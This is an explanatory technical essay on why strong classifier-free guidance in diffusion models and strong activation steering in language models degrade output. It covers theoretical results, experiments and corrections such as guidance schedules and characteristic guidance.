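# Why strong steering degrades generative models, and what nonlinear corrections offer

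## Guidance and steering: two ways to push a generative model

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images, text or sound resembling its training data. Users usually want something more specific, such as an image that matches a caption or a chatbot that answers honestly, but retraining the network for each such goal takes a lot of computation. Classifier-free guidance and activation steering take less because they leave the trained network unchanged and intervene while it generates output. Guidance pushes an image generator toward a prompt, while steering pushes a language model toward a behaviour, most often by adding a vector to the numbers inside the network. Both methods let the user set the strength of the push. A moderate push works, but one that is too strong produces garish images or text that repeats a single phrase until it reaches the length limit.

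### Diffusion models and the score

Guidance is used in diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise. Training adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ at some level $\sigma$ to a clean image $x$, giving $z = x + \sigma\varepsilon$, and adjusts the network to recover $x$ from $z$. Because the penalty is the squared error, the best possible output is the average of all the clean images that could have produced $z$. This average, written $\hat x(z,\sigma)$, is blurry at high noise and nearly a clean image at low noise.

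Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, start from Tweedie's formula, which turns this average into the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy images:

$$\nabla_z \log p_\sigma(z) = \frac{\hat x(z,\sigma) - z}{\sigma^2}.$$

The score is a vector from the current noisy image toward the network's best guess at the clean one. It points toward images that are more probable at that noise level.

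To make a new image, a program starts from pure noise and lowers $\sigma$ in steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that this amounts to solving a differential equation. The deterministic version is $dz/d\sigma = (z - \hat x)/\sigma$, so a step that cuts the noise level by a tenth moves the sample $z$ a tenth of the way to the current guess $\hat x$. Its only randomness is in the starting noise. A random sampler denoises more aggressively and adds fresh noise at every step. The two samplers have the same distribution at each noise level, though individual samples take different paths (*A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models*, 2026). That equivalence requires the true score. Guidance replaces the true score, so the two samplers can produce different distributions, and it matters which one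 a theorem about guidance covers.

### Classifier-free guidance

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to do two jobs. Most of the time the network received the image's label or caption $c$ along with the noisy image; some of the time the training program blanked the caption out. (Blanking 10 or 20 percent of captions worked about equally well, and blanking half did worse.) The finished network therefore gives a conditional score $s(z\mid c)$ and an unconditional score $s(z)$. At each sampling step Ho and Salimans computed both and used

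$$\tilde s(z\mid c) = s(z\mid c) + \omega\,\big[s(z\mid c) - s(z)\big].$$

The bracket is the caption's contribution. By Bayes' rule, it equals the gradient of $\log p(c\mid z)$, the log-probability that a classifier would assign to the caption given the noisy image. The extra push therefore makes the sample more recognisable as a $c$ without requiring a trained classifier. Ho and Salimans note that this interpretation holds for exact scores, but the outputs of a real network need not be the gradient of any classifier.

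If the formula worked as intended, it would draw images from the tilted distribution

$$p_\omega(x\mid c) \;\propto\; p(x\mid c)^{1+\omega}\,p(x)^{-\omega} \;\propto\; p(x\mid c)\,p(c\mid x)^{\omega}.$$

Take two pictures that are equally probable given the caption "a malamute", and suppose the implied classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.45 for the second. At $\omega = 3$ the first picture becomes $2^3 = 8$ times as probable as the second. Odd angles and half-hidden dogs drop out. (The sampler does not in fact draw from this distribution, as both Lai and colleagues and Metzer and colleagues point out; the proof belongs to the next case.)

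Papers define the guidance scale in two ways, so published values need converting before they are compared. Ho and Salimans count from zero, as do Metzer and colleagues, so $\omega = 0$ is plain conditional sampling. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, count from one, as do Lai and colleagues. Their combination is $w\,s(z\mid c) + (1-w)\,s(z)$, where $w = 1$ is plain conditional sampling, though Lai and colleagues write $\omega$ instead of $w$. The two conventions agree when $w = 1 + \omega$. All scales from here on use the convention that starts at zero, so a "guidance scale of 15" in the other convention appears as $\omega = 14$.

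The best guidance strength depends on the measure used. Ho and Salimans tracked two scores on 64-by-64-pixel images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The Inception score is higher when a classifier labels the generated images with confidence. With 10 percent blanking, FID improved from 1.80 to 1.55 at $\omega = 0.1$, then steadily worsened, reaching 12.6 at $\omega = 1$ and 26.2 at $\omega = 4$. The Inception score rose throughout, from 54 to 260. Some of that rise is almost automatic, because guidance favours images that are easy to classify. FID worsens partly because the images become less varied, which may not matter to someone who wants a single good picture.

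Metzer and colleagues proved that a better sampler could avoid only part of the damage from guidance. They measured alignment as the average log-probability that the implied classifier gives to the caption, and damage as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another) between the guided images and plain conditional ones. For any given divergence, the tilted distribution has the highest possible alignment. Along the curve of these best tradeoffs, the guidance scale is the rate at which divergence grows with alignment: $d(\text{divergence})/d(\text{alignment}) = \omega$. At $\omega = 3$, a small gain in alignment increases divergence by three times as much. The theorem assumes exact denoisers, which trained networks only approximate. But when Metzer and colleagues estimated the curve for widely used models, ordinary guidance fell short of it,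 so a good part of the damage seems to come from the sampler and could in principle be avoided.

### Steering a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $a$ into next-token probabilities:

$$p(z) = \frac{e^{a_z}}{\sum_{z'} e^{a_{z'}}}.$$

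Raising one logit by 1 multiplies the odds of that token by about 2.7. A program draws a token from the network's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

A language model computes logits from text through a stack of layers, or blocks. For each token, it holds a vector of numbers, the activation $h$, which has 4,096 entries in a mid-sized open model such as Meta's Llama 8B. Each block computes an update from $h$ and adds it back, so $h$ is a running sum of the blocks' contributions, called the residual stream. Each block normalises $h$ before using it, which roughly means dividing the vector by its length, and the model normalises it once more just before computing the logits. The blocks therefore work mainly with the direction of $h$. A push that only lengthens $h$ changes little, while a push far longer than $h$ overwhelms the information already in it.

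Activation steering adds such a push at a chosen layer while the model writes. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, state the rule as

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ the steering strength. The usual recipe for $v$ is a difference of means. In their example the target is safe behaviour around code. They run a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious ones through the model, record the activations at one layer, average each set to get $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, and take $v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$. The recipe rests on the hypothesis that networks store high-level concepts as directions. It also has a short history, which *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) traces: Turner and colleagues used the difference between opposing prompts in 2023, and Rimsky and colleagues averaged such differences over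 many examples a year later to get a steadier direction.

With this $v$, a strength of $\alpha = 1$ moves the average malicious activation exactly onto the average safe one. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the aim of steering as mapping one whole distribution of activations onto another while disturbing unrelated reasoning as little as possible, but a constant shift guarantees only that the averages match. If the safe prompts were also longer or more polite than the malicious ones, $v$ includes some of that difference too.

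Sparse autoencoders also provide steering directions, without needing contrasting prompts. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few features. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature values, and its decoder multiplies each feature's fixed vector by its value and adds the results to approximate the original activation. A penalty on the feature values keeps most of them at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstruction captured at least 65 percent of the variance. One feature's strongest responses were almost all to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. To steer with a feature,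 one can use its decoder vector as $v$ or hold the feature's value at a chosen level.

Features have no labels at first, so people or other language models label each one by reading the texts that activate it. These labels describe what the encoder responds to, but steering uses the decoder, and the two need not match.

People often call all this vector arithmetic, and the phrase covers more than activations. One can fine-tune a model on some behaviour, subtract the old weights from the new ones, and add a multiple of the difference to the original weights. Or one can leave the inside of the network alone and change the logits. This last version is the closest relative of guidance, because adding logits multiplies probabilities: if a program takes the logits with a prompt, adds $\omega$ times their difference from the logits without it, and applies softmax, the next token follows the tilted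 distribution exactly. (Only the next token, though. Whole texts are another matter.)

### Burnt colours and looping phrases

Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, show what strong guidance does to a picture. At $\omega = 14$ the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL produces images with burnt colours, too vivid and too contrasty to pass for photographs. To find the cause they split the guidance update, at each step, into a part parallel to the predicted clean image and a part at right angles to it. Adding the parallel part just multiplies the prediction by

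$$1 + \omega\,\frac{\lVert \Delta_\parallel\rVert}{\lVert \hat x\rVert},$$

when the two point the same way. This is the same operation as turning up the contrast on a screen. Suppose the parallel part is only 5 percent as long as the prediction; at $\omega = 14$ every value still grows by 70 percent in that step. When Sadat and colleagues applied the parallel part alone, saturation went up and quality hardly changed. The part at right angles improved the image without burning it.

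The parallel part can also be large. It made up 50 to 60 percent of the update's length in *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026), where guidance extrapolates from a weak model to a strong one instead of from no caption to a caption.

Turning the gain down repairs only some of the harm. Sadat and colleagues corrected the update by shrinking the parallel part, capping the length of the whole push and subtracting some of the previous pushes. On Stable Diffusion XL, this cut average saturation from 0.28 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered FID only from 26.3 to 25.4. On DiT-XL/2 at $\omega = 3$, FID fell from 19.1 to 9.3. How much harm the correction undoes therefore seems to depend a lot on the model.

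Saharia and colleagues had already encountered the problem while building Google's image generator Imagen, and they described it in terms of pixel values. Training images have values between −1 and 1. Strong guidance produced predictions outside that range, and the sampler fed the results back into the network, which had never trained on anything like them. Some runs diverged. Clipping the values back into range prevented blank images, but the colours stayed oversaturated.

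Failures look different in text, where strong steering can make a model repeat itself. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, steered Llama 8B toward positive sentiment with a difference-of-means vector, setting $\alpha$ to 1.2 times the average length of an activation at the steered layer. Given the opening "as a young child," the model wrote "I was a very good student" and kept repeating that sentence. The sentence is mildly positive, so in a sense the steering worked. At the same strength, another opening led to a clumsy but readable sentence about building a website. Steering with sparse-autoencoder directions also produced loops, such as "the determination of the method for the determination of the method" from a feature for scientific testing methods.

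Looping is common enough that some researchers use it to choose the steering strength $\alpha$. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) starts $\alpha$ at 15 and lowers it by one at a time until the looping stops. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) adds a repetition penalty during generation, which makes the output more usable and presumably also hides some of the damage.

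Luo and colleagues explain the loops as the result of a strong push moving activations off-manifold, outside the region they occupy on ordinary text. This seems very similar to what Saharia and colleagues found with pixel values. The formulas are also similar. Guidance takes the difference between an unconditional and a conditional prediction and continues past the conditional one, while steering takes the difference between two averages and, for $\alpha > 1$, continues past the second. Both then feed the result back into the network, guidance at each step and steering at each token.

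But the resemblance could be shallow. Guidance recomputes its difference at every step for the current image, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector regardless of the text. Guidance also has a stated target, the tilted distribution, so it is possible to prove results about how far a sampler deviates from it. Steering an activation halfway through a network has no such target, and a dozen or more later blocks transform the added vector before it affects the logits.

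It is unclear whether burnt colours and looping phrases have the same cause or only look similar. If they have the same cause, nonlinear corrections from diffusion theory should help language models too, and we might be able to calculate in advance how strongly a model can be steered before its output degrades. These corrections change with the current state instead of adding a fixed vector at a fixed strength. If the causes differ, someone who steers a model toward honesty as a safety measure has to find the limit by trial, separately for each model and each vector.

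## Strong guidance on two separated clusters

Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, proved that classifier-free guidance does not sample from the tilted distribution, and worked out where the samples end up. They studied a very simple case, two separated classes on a line, using the deterministic sampler. On a line, one can follow a single sample from noise to its final position, and its path also explains why strong guidance is so sensitive to errors in the network.

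### Tilting and adding noise do not commute

At zero noise, the guidance formula is exact. Taking the logarithm of the tilted distribution turns the powers $1+\omega$ and $-\omega$ into multipliers, so the gradient of that logarithm is the guided score.

But the sampler spends nearly all its time at higher noise levels. To end up with the tilted distribution, it could follow the score of tilted images with noise added, whose density is

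$$\int p_\omega(x\mid c)\;\mathcal N(z;\,x,\,\sigma^2 I)\,dx.$$

Guidance instead combines the scores of two distributions that already contain noise. The result is the gradient of the logarithm of

$$p_\sigma(z\mid c)^{1+\omega}\;p_\sigma(z)^{-\omega}.$$

The first expression tilts and then adds noise, while the second does the reverse. Adding noise replaces the density at each point with a weighted average of the density around it, and tilting raises densities to powers. The order of averaging and raising to powers matters. For example, squaring 1 and 3 and then averaging gives 5, while averaging first and then squaring gives 4.

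Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived what the deterministic sampler draws from instead. Up to a small cutoff near zero noise, it is

$$\hat p(x)\;\propto\;p(x\mid c)^{1+\omega}p(x)^{-\omega}\,\exp\!\Big(-\omega(1+\omega)\int \sigma\,\big\lVert s(z_\sigma\mid c)-s(z_\sigma)\big\rVert^2 d\sigma\Big),$$

where $z_\sigma$ is the path that the guided sampler takes to reach $x$. The exponential penalises every image whose path runs through regions where the two scores disagree. The penalty disappears at $\omega = 0$ and grows roughly with the square of the scale.

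They checked the formula on ten points on a circle, with a condition that doubles the weight of four neighbouring points. The tilted distribution gives these four equal probability at any $\omega$ because their weights are equal. Among 200,000 guided samples, the rarest of the four was 0.67 times as common as the most common one at $\omega = 2$, and 0.10 times as common at $\omega = 8$. The two points at the ends of the group, next to the disfavoured points, were sampled less often than the two in the middle. The formula predicted these frequencies to within about 2 percent.

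(Two later cases try to close this gap: characteristic guidance evaluates the two scores at shifted points, and another method restores a missing term that favours diversity.)

### Why samples collect at the far edge

In a starker example from Chidambaram and colleagues, each class is uniform on a unit square, one centred at −2 on the horizontal axis and the other at +2, and the target is the right-hand class. The squares do not overlap, so a perfect classifier gives every point in the right-hand square a probability of 1. Raising 1 to any power leaves it unchanged, so the tilted distribution is uniform on that square for every $\omega > 0$. Yet as $\omega$ grows, the guided samples concentrate near the square's right-hand edge, the side farthest from the other class. The classifier's output is the same everywhere in the square, so this shift must come from the noisy stages of sampling.

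Some rearranging shows how. Let $\hat x_+$ be the best guess at the clean point if the noisy sample came from the right-hand class, $\hat x_-$ the best guess if it came from the left, and $q_-$ the probability that it came from the left. The unconditional guess is the average of the two, weighted by probability. Substituting it into the guidance formula gives

$$\hat x_{\text{guided}} = \hat x_+ + \omega\,q_-\,(\hat x_+ - \hat x_-).$$

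So guidance pushes for as long as the noisy sample might still belong to the wrong class. The push has three phases, which one can see by setting $\omega = 10$ and taking the two guesses to be +2 and −2:

- Deep on the left, $q_-$ is close to 1, and the guided guess is $2 + 10\times 4 = 42$.
- Midway between the classes, $q_-$ is one half, and the guided guess is 22.
- Well to the right, $q_-$ is close to zero, and the guided guess falls back to 2.

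The class ends at 2.5, so a sample aimed at 22 or 42 crosses the whole square and comes out on the other side. The push dominates until $q_-$ drops to about $1/\omega$, at a position that moves outward in proportion to $\log\omega$.

The sample then turns back toward its class but arrives late. If it has reached ten times the distance of the far edge, Chidambaram and colleagues' bound implies that the return takes at least nine tenths of the remaining process. Little noise is left by then, so the best guess at the clean point is close to the sample's current position. The sample barely moves any further and stops just inside the outer edge.

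Their theorem makes this precise for classes on the intervals $[\alpha_1,\alpha_2]$ and $[-\alpha_2,-\alpha_1]$ whose densities differ by at most a constant factor. For large enough $\omega$, the final sample lies between

$$\alpha_2\Big(1-\frac{32}{\sqrt{\ln\omega}}\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad\alpha_2,$$

with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast in $\omega$. The constants are terrible. The lower limit is negative until $\omega$ exceeds $e^{1024}$, a number with 445 digits, and Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that they made no effort to find the smallest $\omega$ for which the result holds. The proof establishes the mechanism. At scales that anyone uses, the evidence for the drift comes from simulations.

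They also treated two Gaussian classes with centres at +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Gaussians have no edge, so nothing stops the drift. Let $s$ run from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean data). The guided sampler then follows

$$\frac{dx}{ds} = 1 + \omega\,\big[1-\tanh(s\,x)\big],$$

where the bracket is just $2q_-$. Without guidance every sample moves one unit to the right, which turns noise centred at 0 into data centred at 1. Solving the equation numerically at $\omega = 15$, a sample that starts at 0 ends near 4.4, more than three standard deviations from the centre of its class. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that for large $\omega$ nearly all samples end beyond $\sqrt{\omega+1}/4$, so they move outward without limit.

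Moving away from the wrong class makes the label more certain only on average. In a one-dimensional mixture with two classes, *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) finds that guidance lowers the average reciprocal of the classifier's probability but does not raise that probability for every sample.

### Small errors in the score become large errors in the output

Everything up to this point assumes exact scores. In that case the sample swings out and comes back, and the worst outcome is a lack of variety, but the sample may not come back with a trained network, whose scores are approximate.

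Training minimises the network's average error over noisy versions of real images. If only one in a million of these noisy images falls in a region, the network can be badly wrong there while barely raising the average. This is harmless without guidance because samples almost never pass through the region, but strong guidance sends nearly all of them through it.

Chidambaram and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Choose any tolerance above zero for the mean squared error of the two scores. Then for every sufficiently large $\omega$ there are two classes, and two estimated scores within the tolerance, for which the guided sample ends outside the data with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast in $\omega$. Their construction puts the classes on $[1,2]$ and $[-2,-1]$. Both estimates are exact up to some distance $R$ to the right. Beyond $R$, both equal $-x$, which is the score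 of pure noise. The sampler's velocity is $x$ plus the guided score, so beyond $R$ it is

$$x + (1+\omega)(-x) - \omega(-x) = 0.$$

The sample moves outward until it reaches $R$ and never moves again. Here $R = \ln(\omega)/32$, which is close enough for nearly every sample to reach but far enough out that noisy data almost never get there, so the measured error shrinks roughly as $e^{-R^2/2}$. The sample gets stuck even in exact arithmetic, so rounding is not the cause.

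The theorem's statement about "any nonzero error" concerns the worst case. It rules out a guarantee that every guidance scale is safe whenever the average error is below a given value. It does not imply that every imperfect network fails at some scale, since the errors also have to point the wrong way in the places where the samples go. $R$ also has to lie beyond the data, which in this construction requires $\omega$ above $e^{64}$, so the theorem does not provide a usable limit.

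The mechanism is much more general than the construction. It requires only a push that moves the state outside the region where the network was trained, and a sampler that then relies on the network's output there. Imagen's out-of-range pixel values fit this description, and strongly steered activations seem to as well. The problem could be worse for steering. A perfect score eventually pulls a diffusion sample back to its class, but it isn't obvious that anything in a language model does the same for a steered activation.

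### The largest scale without a swing

If the harm comes from trajectories going past the class and returning, we can choose the guidance scale by checking for that movement. Chidambaram and colleagues proposed using the largest scale at which the average trajectory still moves steadily toward the class without overshooting. We can check this by recording where the samples go, without a theorem about the network.

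On the two squares, they generated 500 samples at each of several scales and tracked their horizontal positions. At high scales, the trajectories pulled back sharply near the end, and some samples finished outside the class. The rule gave $\omega = 3$, which concentrated the samples most while keeping far more of them inside the class than higher scales did.

They then tried MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. MNIST has no horizontal axis, so they generated 100 images of one digit and 100 of the other nine, and used the line between the two averages instead. At high scales, trajectories again swung out along this line and returned, and $\omega = 3$ again looked best for almost every digit. This is encouraging, partly because the MNIST runs used a random sampler, which the theorems do not cover. But they judged quality by eye and compared only a handful of scales.

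The rule failed on ImageNet. With tigers as the target class, the trajectories showed no swing even at $\omega = 24$, where the images were visibly distorted. Chidambaram and colleagues suspect that the classes overlap too much for any single line to separate them. They switched to a cruder test, which measures how far pixel values in the final images fall outside the valid range, and chose the largest scale at which none did. For tigers and peacocks this gave $\omega = 4$, and the images looked good. For killer whales and porcupines some pixel values were already out of range at $\omega = 4$, so the best scale was probably lower. For basketballs the measure did not rise steadily with the scale, and the images were poor throughout.

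The first test looks for a swing during sampling, a warning that may appear before any harm is done. The second looks for stray pixel values, which are themselves the harm, and it was the only useful test on the harder data.

### More dimensions and more classes

Later papers disagree about how much of this result for two classes on a line carries over to photographs. *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance* (Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2026) studied two Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions whose separation grows as $\sqrt d$, with exact scores and a random sampler. In high dimensions, a noisy sample becomes tied to one class quite abruptly, after which $q_-$ is practically zero and guidance has no effect. Any earlier displacement fades before the details form. Guidance at $\omega = 20$ left the spread of the samples unchanged at 1.00 when $d = 200$, but when $d =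 5$ the spread fell to 0.83 and the average overshot its target. An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* (Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2025), put the relative overshoot at about $1/\sqrt d$.

This suggests a nonlinear correction. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues multiplied the guidance term by a power of its own length, so that it fades faster as the two scores converge. In five dimensions, this brought the spread back up from 0.83 to 0.92 at $\omega = 20$. A related power-law rule in the 2025 version improved FID on ImageNet from 2.24 to 2.09 for one model and from 2.23 to 1.86 for another, with no extra computation.

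High dimension removes the distortions in the two-cluster model, but real image generators, which work in thousands of dimensions, still produce oversaturated colours under strong guidance. Imperfect scores could be the reason, and Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues list the assumption of exact scores as a key limitation. *Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models* (Ventura, Achilli and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason, that real models have far more than two classes. It shows that the distortions vanish in high dimension if the number of classes grows more slowly than exponentially with $d$, but not if it grows exponentially. With a continuum of classes, they appear in any dimension. The distortions persist because a sample with so many neighbouring classes stays ambiguous until late, so guidance is still pushing it while the details form.

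Ventura and colleagues point out that ImageNet has about a thousand concepts and that a prompt may combine three to five of them, which allows an enormous number of captions. But a thousand to the fifth power is only about $e^{35}$. That is exponential in the dimension if images vary in a few dozen independent ways, but hardly so if they vary in thousands, so the argument depends on an effective dimension that nobody has established. In their model, the shift of the average also peaks at an intermediate $\omega$ and then declines, so more guidance does not always mean more drift.

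According to *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025), samples crowd toward the edge only in "surface classes", those on the outside of the whole collection of classes. When there are two classes on a line, both are surface classes.

### Several modes within one class

A class usually contains several clusters, or modes. Pictures of bathrooms, for example, might form a large cluster with big windows and a smaller one without. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) models a caption's images as several Gaussian modes and all images together as one broad Gaussian centred at zero. It finds that guidance reduces variety in two stages, with a fairly neutral stage between them.

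Early on, the noise hides the modes, so the conditional guess is roughly the class average, $\bar\mu$. The unconditional guess is roughly zero, which makes the guided guess roughly $(1+\omega)\bar\mu$. The same calculation gave 22 for a class centred at 2. The average lies nearer to the larger mode, and multiplying it by $1+\omega$ moves it further into the region where that mode dominates.

In the middle stage, the modes separate and each sample moves toward one of them. Jin and colleagues proved that, for two modes, there is a region from which every sample reaches the smaller one, and that this region does not depend on $\omega$. Guidance therefore leaves the smaller mode intact at this stage, but few samples reach it because the first stage has already moved them away.

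Late in sampling, each sample is close to one mode, and guidance pulls it toward the centre more strongly than the conditional score alone would. Samples that started apart become nearly identical.

*Particle Dynamics of Flow Matching and Classifier-Free Guidance from a Stagewise Geometry* (2026) reports the same overall path in a synthetic test with five clusters. Guided samples first head toward a point beyond the average of the target class and later turn back toward its cluster.

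Jin and colleagues tested the early and late effects on a text-to-image model. With strong early guidance, the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean" produced mostly cool-toned rooms with large windows, and with weak early guidance the layouts varied more. To test the late effect, they started from identical noise, added small disturbances halfway, and measured how much the final images differed. The mean squared difference was 0.0103 when guidance stayed weak and 0.0025 when it became strong late.

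The obvious remedy is to guide weakly at the start, strongly in the middle and weakly at the end. Jin and colleagues compared such a schedule with constant guidance, using ten network evaluations per image:

| $\omega$ | FID, constant | FID, varying | Saturation, constant | Saturation, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.3 | 27.9 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 29.3 | 27.7 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 32.9 | 28.5 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
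| 8 | 39.0 | 30.3 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

With constant guidance at $\omega = 8$, the correction by Sadat and colleagues, which shrinks the part of the push parallel to the image, reduced FID only to 35.0. The timing of the push seems to matter more here than its direction. Large steps also cause part of the damage. With 20 evaluations instead of ten, constant guidance at $\omega = 8$ reached an FID of 29.1, close to the varying schedule's 28.5, but its saturation was still higher, at 0.48 compared with 0.33.

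Jiang and Ma derived a schedule of the same shape from their formula for the guided distribution. In a standard noise schedule, constant guidance gives the noisiest stage about 200 times the weight of the cleanest, so they rebalanced the weights. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 at $\omega = 22$, with eight evaluations per image, this lowered saturation from 0.47 to 0.33, the same as in real photographs. FID improved from 82.3 to 74.5, but constant guidance at $\omega = 6$ scored 67.7, so by this measure strong enough guidance makes images worse even when it is well timed.

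## Characteristic guidance: correcting the guided score

A schedule changes the strength of guidance at each stage, but the sampler still evaluates both scores at the same noisy image and combines them with a linear formula. *Characteristic Guidance* (Zheng and Lan, 2024) instead shifts the noisy image by a different amount for each score before evaluating that score. For Gaussian data, this gives the exact score of the tilted distribution at every noise level. The method needs no training and works with existing samplers, though each step takes more computation.

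### Dynamic thresholding, the older remedy

Before characteristic guidance, the standard remedy for strong guidance was dynamic thresholding, which Saharia and colleagues introduced with Imagen. Plain clipping left Imagen's colours oversaturated, so dynamic thresholding also rescales the image. At each step, it finds a magnitude that nearly all pixel values in the predicted clean image stay within. If that magnitude is 3, it clips the values to between −3 and 3, then divides them all by 3.

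Thresholding works when the numbers are pixel colours, which have a fixed valid range. But Stable Diffusion and many other generators are latent diffusion models, which denoise a compressed code and convert it to pixels only at the end, and the entries of the code have no such range. Users of these models used a workaround called "scale mimic", which mixes the thresholded code with one from a lower guidance scale. Thresholding also does little to correct content. When Zheng and Lan generated pictures of a girl doing a handstand, it mainly changed the colours, while their own method also repaired some of the anatomy.

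### The equation that every score satisfies

Let $x_0$ be a clean image and $x$ the noisy one. Zheng and Lan use a noising process that fades the image as it adds noise:

$$x = e^{-t/2}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-e^{-t}}\;\varepsilon.$$

At $t=0$ the image is clean, and at large $t$ almost nothing is left but noise. The Fokker–Planck equation describes how the density of noisy images changes with $t$. It is linear, so adding two solutions gives another solution. But the score comes from the logarithm of the density, so its equation is nonlinear:

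$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial t} = \tfrac12\Big[\nabla(s\cdot x) + \nabla^2 s + \nabla\lVert s\rVert^2\Big].$$

The first term comes from the fading. The second, the Laplacian, is a sum of second derivatives that smooths the score as the noise spreads. The third is quadratic in the score.

The conditional and unconditional scores both satisfy this equation, and so does the score of tilted images with noise added. The guided score does not. It passes through the two linear terms without trouble, but the square of a combination differs from the combination of the squares:

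$$\lVert(1+\omega)s_c-\omega s_u\rVert^2-(1+\omega)\lVert s_c\rVert^2+\omega\lVert s_u\rVert^2=\omega(1+\omega)\lVert s_c-s_u\rVert^2,$$

where $s_c$ is the conditional score and $s_u$ the unconditional one. The amount by which guidance violates the equation is half the gradient of this expression, apart from its sign. Zheng and Lan call it the mixing error. (Their printed formula omits the half.) The factor $\omega(1+\omega)$ is 2 at $\omega=1$, 20 at $\omega=4$ and 870 at $\omega=29$, so an error that hardly matters at low scales can dominate at high ones.

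Jiang and Ma derived the same expression from the densities. The densities tilted at each noise level satisfy the Fokker–Planck equation only with an extra term. As sampling proceeds, this term adds probability where the two scores disagree more than average and removes it where they disagree less. A sampler that only moves samples cannot add or remove probability, so it misses the tilted distribution.

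The mixing error is a gradient, so it depends on how the difference between the two scores varies from place to place. If both distributions are Gaussian with the same variance, their scores differ by the same vector everywhere, so the mixing error is zero and plain guidance is exact at any scale.

### Combining the scores at a shared clean image

The guided combination is correct at $t=0$, but we still need to find the score that starts there and satisfies the equation at every later $t$. The Laplacian is the main obstacle, so Zheng and Lan assume that it is zero. They call this the harmonic ansatz, since a function with zero Laplacian is called harmonic. The assumption holds exactly for Gaussian data, where the score is linear in $x$.

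Without the Laplacian, the method of characteristics can solve the equation. The method looks for curves along which the solution changes in a simple, known way. Here the curve that starts at the clean point $x_0$ is

$$x(t)=e^{-t/2}x_0-(1-e^{-t})\,s(x(t),t),\qquad s(x(t),t)=e^{t/2}\,s(x_0,0).$$

The score at the clean end therefore determines the score along the whole curve.

Solving the first equation for $x_0$ gives $x_0=e^{t/2}\,[x+(1-e^{-t})\,s(x,t)]$, which is Tweedie's formula for a noising process that fades the image as it adds noise. The curve through a noisy image therefore starts at the denoiser's best guess of the clean image.

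The guided, conditional and unconditional scores each have their own curves. Zheng and Lan take the three that start at the same clean point, where the linear combination is correct, and follow them to time $t$. By then the curves have separated and pass through three different noisy images: $x$, $x_1$ and $x_2$. All three scores have grown by the same factor, so the combination is still correct:

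$$s_{\text{guided}}(x)=(1+\omega)\,s(x_1\mid c)-\omega\,s(x_2).$$

Some algebra then gives the two shifted images:

$$x_1=x+\omega\,\Delta x,\qquad x_2=x+(1+\omega)\,\Delta x,$$
$$\Delta x=(1-e^{-t})\,\big[s(x_1\mid c)-s(x_2)\big].$$

Plain guidance evaluates both models at the same noisy image, where their estimates of the clean image differ. Characteristic guidance finds a noisy image for each model such that the two estimates match, and combines the scores at those images. Zheng and Lan proved that this leaves no mixing error if the harmonic assumption holds and the steps are infinitely small.

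### One step in numbers

Take a single number instead of an image. Let the conditional distribution be Gaussian with mean 5 and variance 1, and the unconditional one Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 5. Choose the moment when $e^{-t}=0.5$, so that signal and noise have equal weight, and set $\omega=4$ and $x=0$. Zheng and Lan's networks predict the noise $\varepsilon$, which is the score multiplied by $-\sqrt{1-e^{-t}}$, or about −0.707. The exact predictions are

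$$\varepsilon(x\mid c)=0.707\,x-2.5,\qquad \varepsilon(x)=0.236\,x.$$

At $x=0$ these equal −2.5 and 0, so plain guidance predicts noise of $5\times(-2.5)-4\times 0=-12.5$. Removing that noise gives a best guess of 12.5 for the clean value. The tilted distribution has a mean of 5.95 and a standard deviation of 0.49, so the guess is more than 13 standard deviations above the mean.

For the correction, $x_1=4\Delta x$ and $x_2=5\Delta x$. Substituting these into the equation for the shift gives

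$$\Delta x = 1.768-1.167\,\Delta x,$$

so $\Delta x\approx0.816$. The conditional model then predicts −0.192 at $x_1=3.26$, and the unconditional model predicts 0.962 at $x_2=4.08$. Their combination is $5\times(-0.192)-4\times0.962=-4.81$.

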